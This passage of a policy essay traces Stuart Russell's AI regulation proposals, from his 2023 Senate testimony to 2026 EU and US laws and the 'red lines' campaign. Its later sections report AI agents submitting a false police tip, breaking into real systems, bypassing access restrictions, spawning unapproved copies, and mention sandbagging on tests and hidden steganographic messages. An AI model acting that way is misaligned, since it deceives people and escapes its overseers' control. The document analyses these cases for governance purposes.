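The pause letter asked companies to stop for a few months. Four months later, on 25 July 2023, Russell asked Congress for permanent rules when he testified alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The official transcript is the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Four days before the hearing, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies. Russell pointed out that the companies had listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour by AI systems but had promised only to "give significant attention" to them. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, called the commitments unspecific and unenforceable.

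### What Russell asked for

Russell wanted Congress to treat AI like other risky products, which must meet safety criteria before they can be sold. He told the senators that sandwiches had far more regulations than AI systems. But he admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a rule that would ban only the systems that threaten human extinction, so most of his requests were for measures that didn't depend on knowing this.

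He first proposed licensing companies that provide AI and registering hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He called these measures a prerequisite for effective regulation, since a regulator can't recall a system it doesn't know about.

He also wanted a new federal agency, which would bring expertise into government and could change its rules faster than Congress can pass laws. As evidence, he cited the European Union's AI Act, whose drafters had to add a new section for language models because nobody had been thinking about them when the work began. A single agency could also represent the United States in international talks. Bengio agreed, saying that ten agencies might each do useful work but the country would still need one voice.

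He pressed hardest for forced withdrawal. If a system broke certain rules, for instance by copying itself or defaming a real person, its provider would have to take it off the market at once and might also pay a fine. He estimated that AGI start-ups were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no government agency could match that spending. He argued that a company may go out of business if it can't sell its system until it shows that the fault will never recur, so it has a strong incentive to spend its own money on understanding the system or building one it does understand.

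Applied literally, this rule would have taken every popular chatbot off the market in 2023, because they all sometimes made up facts about real people. Russell expected the companies to argue that language models have no notion of truth, and told the senators that this was "no excuse."

Providers would also have to build in a way to shut down a system and any copies it had made, and use it if the system began replicating or breaking into other computers. Users would have an absolute right to know whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. That request is the easiest to enforce, since a company knows when it is using a chatbot, even if it doesn't understand how the chatbot works.

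He also asked for research money. Foundations and private individuals were paying for most AI safety research, and he liked the idea of an international body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He wanted researchers to have a legal right of access to large platforms. His group had negotiated with one for three years, but the company backed out at the end. An official at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, told him he was about the tenth person to report such an experience.

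### What the senators asked him

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. Russell said no, and added that passing a law would not be enough. He estimated that people on the federal Do Not Call list received hundreds of billions of illegal calls a year, perhaps a trillion. That is much too high, since Americans were getting about 50 billion automated calls a year in total, but he was right that the government enforced the law against very few of the illegal calls.

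Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was worried about fake videos of politicians and doubted that a small "produced by AI" notice at the end would help. Russell compared better labels to the rules requiring credit card companies to print their interest rates in large type. She answered that a credit card offer was hardly comparable to a fake report of a nuclear explosion. He then suggested a big red frame around every machine-generated image, but neither of them explained how to make forgers comply.

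Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, remembered that many consumers ignored recalls. He wanted "a cop on the beat" and a requirement that companies report dangerous incidents, which all three witnesses supported. The problem of ignored recalls applies mainly to models that people download, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once.

Blumenthal also feared that the industry would capture its regulator, and wanted citizens themselves to be able to sue AI companies. He and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal protection that social media platforms have.

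Hawley was more worried about who would own the technology. He questioned Amodei about Google's reported $300 million investment in Anthropic, which had given Google at least a tenth of the company. He feared a dystopia in which two or three corporations controlled AI and acted like governments.

### Where Amodei differed

Amodei agreed with much of this, including the shutdown mechanism and recalls, but he would have started with tests. He wanted every powerful new model to pass a set of tests before release, some run by outside parties and government security experts, with recalls in case the tests turned out to be wrong.

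Amodei warned that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that without good measurements any regulator would be "a rubber stamp". He therefore asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, and a national computing resource for researchers. Russell had "no doubt" that the country would need a new agency, but Amodei didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as they began quickly. He was aiming for 2025 or 2026 because he expected AI to become seriously useful to makers of biological weapons within two or three years.

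Russell thought companies might have to abandon their method of building AI, whereas Amodei asked for a better way to inspect what they already built. Amodei's argument isn't wrong just because inspection suits a company that sells language models. His emphasis on measurement also exposes a gap in Russell's plan, because an agency can recall a system only after somebody has noticed what it did.

By September 2026, Russell's and Amodei's positions were closer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Russell replied in the Guardian, and InternetUA reported the exchange that month. He objected that safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown provides, and compared AI to new aircraft, which enter service only after passing their tests, even if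 that takes more than a year. But he noted that Amodei also wanted models above a certain capability to have safety certificates, and considered this much the same as his own proposal. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, sets out principles for AI legislation.

### One principle for the Senate forum

On 6 December 2023 Russell submitted a statement to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". He referred the senators to his July testimony for the list of measures and focused on one principle, that developers should have to demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. He also argued that countries could agree on such rules, since none wants to lose control of its machines, and cited the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals as a precedent.

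This demand was stricter than forced withdrawal because a company would have to meet the burden of proof before selling its product, instead of being punished afterward. The senators were more receptive to licensing. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for a law with an independent licensing body, but Congress never passed it.

### Europe

Russell had more direct influence in Europe. He had given the AI Act's early drafting team what he called extensive analysis, and had advised members of the European Parliament. The original draft classified AI systems by use, which left no obvious place for general-purpose chatbots. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy wanted only codes of conduct for makers of general-purpose models, but the final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives those makers binding duties.

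Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who releases a new general-purpose model in the EU to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

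The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That is the closest any major law has come to the withdrawal rule Russell requested in 2023. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before release, so a dangerous model could be in use for months before officials acted.

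AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) describes AI regulation as entering its enforcement phase, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the European rules. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, would be postponed from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into regulated products. According to Stellar Moments, Russell accuses the companies of calling for regulation in public while their lobbyists work to "eviscerate" the Act.

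### California and New York

The American bill closest to Russell's list was California's SB 1047. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued developers who broke the rules. In August 2024 Russell, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support, calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

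The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used for anything risky, and could give the public a false sense of security. His first objection is a fair criticism of a rule based on cost, since smaller models can do harm too. But an extinction risk, if there is one, is much more likely to come from the most capable systems, and a developer can estimate the cost of training a model before anyone knows what it can do.

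Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to follow them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowing employees and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and does not include a shutdown requirement or compulsory audits.

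New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee the developers. The version legislators first passed would also have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill rewritten to resemble California's law, without that ban.

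Both states thus enacted disclosure laws. A company can comply by publishing a weak safety plan and following it. Disclosure is still useful because regulators and courts can hold the company to its written promises. But Russell wanted the state to decide whether a plan was good enough, and neither law gives it that power.

### Washington

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs to the government, a modest form of registration. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. His administration also renamed the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models with the companies' consent, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

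Congress has acted on narrower harms, as in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Broader proposals multiplied in 2026, and by September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

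A Senate draft in September went further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, and override state laws. The power to block a release would matter more to Russell than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But a final bill that kept the override and weakened that power would leave him worse off, since California's law is already in force.

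Neither draft has become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a federal standard. InternetUA reports that in September he dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "fake".

### Liability and the Boeing example

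Russell now also makes his case through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit founded in 2024. It held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025 and issued a ten-point call to action, as the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports. Its second conference, at UNESCO House in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. The association is run by volunteers and refuses corporate gifts.

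Stellar Moments lists its policy priorities for 2026:

- the right to know whether one is talking to a machine
- privacy for conversations with AI
- limits on weapons that choose their own targets
- behavioural red lines, with proof of compliance before release
- protection against systems that make children emotionally dependent on them

One idea is to bar members from working on such weapons, much as the American Medical Association tells doctors not to take part in executions. This list does not include licensing or a federal agency, both of which were central to Russell's 2023 testimony.

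In the association's January 2026 session, Russell made his strongest case for liability. He complained that software companies sign away responsibility in their user agreements, and cited a Microsoft licence that capped its liability at $5. He argued that if companies had to pay for the harm they caused, they would need insurance, and insurers would insist on safe practices. His example was early household electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions until insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify equipment.

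His other example was the Boeing 737 Max. In his account, Boeing bypassed airworthiness certification to get the plane to market quickly. Two crashes killed 346 people, the affair cost about $80 billion, and the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus. He concluded that deregulation had caused the harm that people usually blame on regulation.

"Bypassed" is too strong, because the Federal Aviation Administration did certify the plane. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had misled it about the software involved in the crashes. The case also supports certification better than it supports liability. Boeing knew that a crash could cost it a fortune and misled the agency anyway, so the fear of lawsuits may not make AI companies careful either.

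Liability also gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a system with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected bill is only $100 million, and liability gives it 1% of the incentive it should have. Insurance doesn't solve this, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. If the worst accident would cost $1 billion, the company could pay in full and the incentive would be right. Liability therefore suits defamation, fraud and ordinary accidents much better than the loss of control that worries Russell most.

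The European Union has gone further than the United States on liability. Its revised product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, and an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not defamation. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

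| What Russell asked for | Closest law, December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for providers | None in the EU or the US | The whole measure |
| Registration | EU developers notify the Commission of the largest models | Any US federal register |
| A dedicated agency | The EU's AI Office; a New York office from 2027 | A US federal regulator |
| Withdrawal after a violation | The Commission can require a recall | Automatic withdrawal; any US equivalent |
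| Ability to shut a system down | SB 1047 would have required it | A general duty for the largest models |
| Right to know it is a machine | EU rule since August 2026; California's law on companion chatbots | A US federal right |
| Safety research | Public institutes in the UK, the US and elsewhere | An international centre like CERN |
| Liability | EU product rules from 9 December 2026 | A US federal law |

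### Would licences protect the big companies?

Andrew Ng, who opposed the pause, has accused large technology companies of exaggerating the risk of extinction to win rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Rules could plausibly have that effect, since a $2 million safety review would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run but triple the cost of a $1 million one.

Russell replied to the Senate that licences need not be onerous. An American restaurant needs about ten permits to open, and about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. That answers the complaint about paperwork, but a health inspector knows what a safe kitchen looks like, and Russell had just told the senators that nobody knows what a safe AI system looks like.

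A requirement for proof would probably not favour the largest companies, because on Russell's account none of them could meet it. The objection that regulation entrenches large companies applies better to Amodei's testing regime. Anthropic had spent six months examining biological risks with leading experts, while Blumenthal mentioned another company that had used graduate students for the same job. If the law required leading experts, small developers would struggle to pay for them. Legislators can address this simply by exempting companies below a certain size, as SB 53 does.

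The threat to open models is more serious, because anyone can download, alter and redistribute them. Russell told the Senate forum that removing a downloaded model's safety training was "trivially easy". He also cited an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign against the United States, which cost roughly $20 million, would now cost about $1,000. He proposed that a recall should reach every copy, and that copies should have to register themselves and contain code that lets a regulator shut them down.

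The shutdown requirement would end open models as people now use them. Anyone who can remove safety training can probably remove the shutdown code too, so the rule would work only if computers refused to run altered copies. Russell proposes hardware checks of that kind. At the hearing, he also suggested making developers liable for misuse. He said a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets could not escape blame for a bomb by printing a warning on the packet.

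Bengio and Amodei shared his concern but disagreed with him about where to set the limit. Amodei said that small and medium-sized open models did more good than harm, and that he objected to where the largest ones were heading. A company that runs a model itself can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change the model, but it can do none of these once the model is public. That is a good reason to treat the most capable open models more strictly, but it does not justify requiring a shutdown switch in every student's project.

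### Would rules hand China the lead?

InternetUA reports Trump's version of this objection, that legal limits on AI would weaken the United States and help China. Russell, who had visited China a month before the Senate hearing, told Blumenthal that Americans had slightly overstated the threat and that Chinese laboratories had mostly built inferior copies of American systems. He had sat on a panel giving awards to China's top 50 AI start-ups, about 40 of which sold mainly to the state security services. His assessment proved a poor guide to later Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi.

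In January 2026 he returned to a better argument from the pause debate, saying that China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world". Chinese companies must submit chatbots to the authorities for a security assessment before offering them to the public, so strict rules don't automatically make a country fall behind in AI. But the Chinese government had softened the requirement for true output that he cited in 2023, and its final rules only required companies to improve accuracy. The rules are also largely about political content and don't require a developer to prove that a system will never copy itself, so China's experience doesn't show how that requirement would affect a country's AI development.

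Russell also thinks the answer has to be international. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that a few countries develop AI but its harms cross every border, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A treaty would remove the fear of falling behind, because everyone would accept the same limits. Until then, a government that adopts his rules alone risks its companies losing ground. Russell told the senators that there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", but a rule that keeps a useful system off the market for a year clearly delays its benefits. He would do better to argue that the delay is worthwhile.

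## Behaviours that no AI system should be allowed to show

If a rule only requires AI to be "safe", developers have to prove something that nobody has defined. Since his Senate testimony, Russell has therefore put more weight on forbidding particular acts. In January 2025 he told reporters at a financial forum in Hong Kong that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to write down what safety means. But he said people can list some things "you definitely don't want the systems to do" (China Daily, 2025), which he calls behavioural red lines. His examples were AI systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons.

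The claim that an AI system never copies itself without permission is narrower than the claim that it is safe, which covers every harm it could cause, including harms that nobody has imagined. An investigator can recognise unauthorised copying when it happens, and an engineer can try to make it impossible. Software engineers have long worked with narrow claims of this kind. They call a statement that some bad thing never happens a "safety property", a term the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. For example, an engineer can prove that a traffic-light controller never shows green in both directions at a crossroads, but the crossroads may still be dangerous because drivers can ignore a red light. Likewise, an AI system that never crossed a red line could still do a lot of harm.

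Russell's support for red lines is compatible with his own theory if the prohibitions apply to developers. His King Midas argument applies to a written list of prohibitions as much as to a written objective. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he compared such lists to tax law, which still has loopholes after thousands of years of drafting, and argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine with a reason to get around a prohibition will find a way. A company that adds the rule "do not copy yourself" to a machine that has a reason to copy itself, such as survival, has made the mistake Russell warned about. The law he wants would require the company to find a design that gives the machine no such reason.

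### Limits on people and limits on machines

The most careful account of the idea is the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which Russell and eight other members of a Forum expert council contributed in 2025. It distinguishes unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. Red lines on use restrict people, as when the EU's AI Act limits how they may use AI for video surveillance. Red lines on behaviour restrict the system itself, whether or not a person has asked it to act that way.

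The researchers give the example of an AI agent that could carry out a legitimate request by spying through a webcam. Suppose a man asks his assistant whether his flatmate is home to sign for a parcel. The request is harmless, but the agent would cross the line if it switched on the flatmate's camera to look. A ban on using AI for surveillance might not catch this, because the man never meant to spy on anyone.

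The distinction also affects when the law can act. Governments usually punish misuse afterwards, as they do other human wrongdoing. For behavioural lines, Russell and his co-authors also envisage duties on the designer before release, depending on how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could prevent it. A single exchange can cross both kinds of line, as when a terrorist misuses a chatbot by asking for a pathogen recipe and the chatbot misbehaves by supplying it.

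Russell had been working towards such a list since his July 2023 testimony, in which he named self-copying and defamation as grounds for withdrawing an AI system. Fortune (2023) reported that he proposed at the CogX technology festival that September that governments around the world set red lines.

An early joint list of prohibited behaviours came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings between Western and Chinese scientists that Russell helped to convene. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. According to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), their red lines included bans on AI that improves or duplicates itself and on AI that develops weapons of mass destruction. The Beijing statement also covers power-seeking, serious cyberattacks and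 deceiving developers or regulators.

On some points the Beijing scientists were stricter than the World Economic Forum group. They wrote that no system should be *able* to copy itself without human approval, while the later group wrote that systems must not do so. A good coding agent that could read its own parameter files and rent a server would probably be able to copy itself, so the Beijing version would rule it out even if it never did.

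The Beijing version would be easier to check, though. A tester can tell the model to try its hardest to copy itself and see whether it succeeds, but a model that holds back on purpose could pass the test. To check the later version, the tester has to predict whether the model will copy itself without being told to.

### Nine candidates

Russell and his co-authors want a red line to have three properties. Clarity means that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that crossing the line does severe harm and that people generally agree the act is wrong. Universality means that the line applies in every context, place and period.

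They add that a useful line must take much more work to comply with than adding an output filter, which is a separate program that reads what a model produces and blocks forbidden material. If a company could comply just by adding a filter, it would learn nothing about the model, and the law would do little to improve safety engineering.

This condition can count against red lines that would benefit the public. If a company has to disclose that its ordinary chatbot is a machine, it only needs to put a notice on the screen. The same duty is harder to meet for an agent that emails strangers, because the agent writes the messages and they may go unchecked.

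The nine candidate lines are listed below with the part of each that leaves the most room for argument.

| The system must not | What people could argue about |
|---|---|
| Copy itself | Only copies made "autonomously" count |
| Break into computer systems | Who can authorise access |
| Advise on weapons of mass destruction | How much help counts as facilitating |
| Physically attack people | Authorised military uses are "(possibly)" exempt |
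| Pass itself off as human | When and to whom it must disclose |
| Defame real people | What is false, and what is damaging |
| Spy on third parties | The surveillance has to be "improper" |
| Pass on private information | The law may require it |
| Discriminate | The bias has to be "inappropriate" |

The last column is more damaging to some lines than to others. A court can usually find out whether a computer's owner gave permission to enter it, but a rule against "inappropriate" bias doesn't specify which biases are inappropriate.

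### Three lines put to the test

Self-replication is a fairly clear category, because copying leaves traces, such as a large file moving or a new program starting. Permission is harder to define. Companies copy their models onto thousands of machines to serve customers, and agents routinely launch more copies of the same model to share a task. In the incident that Paul Christiano described in Toronto, a Claude agent created a second agent to vouch for its malicious code. If the second agent ran on the same model and nobody had approved it, that looks like self-replication even if no parameters moved. A regulator could settle such cases by defining self-replication to include any running copy that the operator has not approved.

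The line also passes the other tests. Nobody needs an AI system that spreads without permission, and copies that survive a shutdown defeat the most basic safeguard. Probably no country would want this on its own networks. Filtering the model's words would achieve little, because replication takes ordinary steps such as opening an account and copying a file. The developer would have to restrict what the system can reach, monitor what it does and have some reason to believe that it won't try to copy itself.

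Advice on weapons of mass destruction is obviously unacceptable, but Russell and his co-authors admit that it is difficult to define. Whether advice is effective depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. The same explanation of how to grow a bacterium could help a student with homework or give someone else the information they lacked to make a weapon.

Researchers try to measure such help with uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. Even with perfect measurements, lawmakers would have to choose whether to limit the relative or the absolute increase in a person's chance of success. Suppose a chatbot raises a novice's chance of making a working weapon from 0.1% to 1%, and a trained virologist's from 20% to 22%. The novice's chance grows tenfold but by less than one percentage point, while the virologist's grows by only a tenth but by two percentage points.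 A legal limit on the relative increase could forbid helping the novice and allow helping the virologist, and a limit on the absolute increase could do the reverse.

The line is close to universal for biological and chemical weapons, which almost every country has renounced by treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, recognises five states that may keep nuclear weapons, and their laboratories may well want AI's help. The output-filter condition gives a mixed result, because filters can block the names and formulas of known agents, but an attacker can split a dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones.

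Defamation is the weakest candidate for a ban. A system can avoid making false statements about people only if it can tell which statements are false. The law has grey areas even when the facts are known, and it differs between countries. In England, a defendant who relies on truth has to prove it, while an American public figure has to prove that the statement was false and that the speaker knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. In Japan, even a true statement can be defamatory. Defamatory statements also vary in severity, from a false accusation of murder to a false report that a mayor was late for a meeting.

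Filters are tempting because they can block false claims about a person without making the model more accurate. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its replies when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison. The filter blocked that claim, but it also blocked true statements about him.

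Russell and his co-authors conceded that defamation doesn't fully meet their criteria, and they had similar doubts about discrimination because countries protect different groups. They could admit this because they were not proposing that governments enact all nine lines. They offered the list as a starting point and wrote that agreeing on suitable lines and exact definitions would take much more work.

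### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, in an automated Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It claimed to remember somebody "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The website gave no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

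The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned about it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

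The World Economic Forum's red line against impersonation fits this case best. It requires AI systems to disclose that they are not human, but this one instead claimed to have seen somebody in a street. The model crossed the line on a literal reading, but not if crossing it requires deceiving a person, because the spam filter caught the message first.

The tip doesn't count as defamation, since it named nobody and matched no description. If the page had described a suspect, the same words could have strengthened a case against a real person. The model didn't break into anything, because the form was open to the public.

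None of the nine lines covers the most obvious wrong, giving the police false evidence about a murder. Pennsylvania already makes it an offence for a person to pretend to have information about a crime while knowing they have none, but a prosecutor would struggle to show what a language model knows. A behavioural line could avoid that question by forbidding the act regardless of the system's state of mind.

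A detector that read only the text of the tip could hardly have identified it as false, since an honest witness might write the same sentences. Anthropic was better placed than the police because it knew that a machine had written them, and a language model could not have been at the murder scene. But a general rule can't rely on that alone. If a real witness dictated the tip and asked Claude to submit it, the same words would come from the same sender, and the tip would be true. The detector would have to check the whole record of the session to see whether the memory came from a person, which in the Philadelphia case it did not.

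Such a check is feasible for one session but harder across all of a company's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for a different fault, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. An earlier, narrower search had missed an incident from January. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 transcripts would produce about 4,800 false alarms across all 481 million.

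The break-ins are much easier to classify than the tip. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the testers had connected it to the internet by mistake. That might matter to a court assigning blame, but it makes no difference under the red line, because the systems were real and their owners had not given permission.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four groups of incidents, one of which includes the Philadelphia tip. In another, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, which clearly crosses the line against breaking into computers. In a third, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, which probably crosses the same line. In the fourth, it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool, which none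 of the nine lines covers.

### The Global Call

On 22 September 2025, Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a United Nations meeting in New York. CHAI organised it with the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the first signatories included more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. The totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations.

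The signatories ask governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They include Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, and people at the companies the red lines would restrict, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

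The Global Call for AI Red Lines (*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*) doesn't commit its signatories to any particular line. In the accompanying questions and answers, the organisers give examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They sort their examples into uses and behaviours, as Russell and his co-authors do, but classify some differently. They list impersonation as a use, and their version protects "users" from being deceived. That wording might not have covered the Philadelphia police, who were not using Claude.

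Their line on replication, like the Beijing one, would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation. The organisers cite a forecast in which the median expert expects AI systems to be able to replicate and spread across the internet on their own by 2027. If the forecast is right, a line agreed at the end of 2026 would soon start banning new models, and companies would have a strong reason to oppose it.

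In December 2025, The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed session in London as part of the annual Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, describes the limits they discussed, not all of which had full agreement. One would stop AI from deciding criminal sentences. Another would ban systems that update their own parameters while running. A third would keep models off the market if they could hide messages in ordinary-looking text (steganography), in case they used this ability to conspire.

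Some of these proposals are stricter than they look. The participants wanted to forbid public systems from being able to generate sexual images of children. They also argued that nobody can make a language model completely proof against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. If both points are right, a developer could make a general-purpose model comply with the ban only by removing the ability, for instance by keeping the necessary material out of its training. Russell would accept that kind of conclusion, but probably not all the participants would, since they included people from frontier AI companies.

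### What governments have done

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines proposed a timetable. Governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a list. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution or a group of willing states would open treaty negotiations.

The organisers' account of the campaign, written before the Geneva meeting, describes activity but no agreement. They met diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries. UNESCO formed a working group on red lines, and France made AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency. Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed guardrails for AI at a summit. The account is somewhat generous, since its list of leaders who have voiced support for binding rules includes Pope Francis,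 who died five months before the campaign began.

Less than four weeks remain before the deadline. The G20 summit in the United States on 14 and 15 December is the last event that the Athens participants chose for promoting red lines in 2026.

Governments have found it easier to agree on how people should use AI than on how AI systems should behave. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Governments could keep both promises without any advance in computer science, because the promises were about what people would do. To promise that no AI system in their country will ever copy itself, they would need knowledge about the systems that developers don't yet have.

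### Too vague or too narrow

A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the Call, suspects that useful red lines will be hard to define clearly without also forbidding good uses of AI, such as self-driving cars. The commenter concedes that Russell has one or two plausible candidates, such as self-replication, but says these would cover only a small part of the problem.

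The clearest of the nine lines, on replication and breaking into computers, cover only a few of the ways an AI system could do harm. Discrimination affects many more people, but people disagree on its definition. The list also omits blackmail and ignoring an order to stop, two of the behaviours with the most experimental evidence.

Participants in the London discussions had the same problem. They wanted to ban "superhuman persuasion" but disagreed about how much influence would count as manipulation and how to prove that a system had caused it. They also noted that companies already use AI to improve AI, so any threshold for forbidden self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary.

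Russell and his co-authors answer that they never meant the lines to cover every kind of bad behaviour. Much of the benefit would be indirect, because a developer might have to understand a system well enough to predict other things about it in order to guarantee with high confidence that it won't copy itself. This is a good argument for lines that developers can satisfy only by understanding their systems. It is weaker for the line against replication, because a company could lock the parameters inside machines that the model can't reach and learn nothing about what the model would do if it got out.

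The Global Call can also be criticised for avoiding blunt language to attract a wider range of signatories. It mentions engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and the loss of human control, but not extinction, the danger Russell talks about most. An economist or a former minister can sign it without taking a position on whether machines might kill everyone. Russell comes closer to mentioning extinction in his comment on the campaign's website, where he urges world powers to make sure that highly capable AI is not the last event in human history.

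The organisers defend the breadth by describing red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree, since even enemies want to avoid disasters that cross borders. People who wanted a blunter demand could sign the Statement on Superintelligence a month later, as Russell did. But the omission is a drawback, because a government that thinks the worst outcome is disinformation will probably accept weaker enforcement than one that fears extinction.

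As evidence that agreement is possible, the organisers cite treaties that rivals negotiated during and after the Cold War, including the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The chemical weapons convention created an inspection body that has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. But the biological weapons convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, ratified it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for more than fifteen years. Many of the experts in London feared that AI red lines would be "purely symbolic" without technical means of verifying them.

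## Making developers prove that a system stays within the limits

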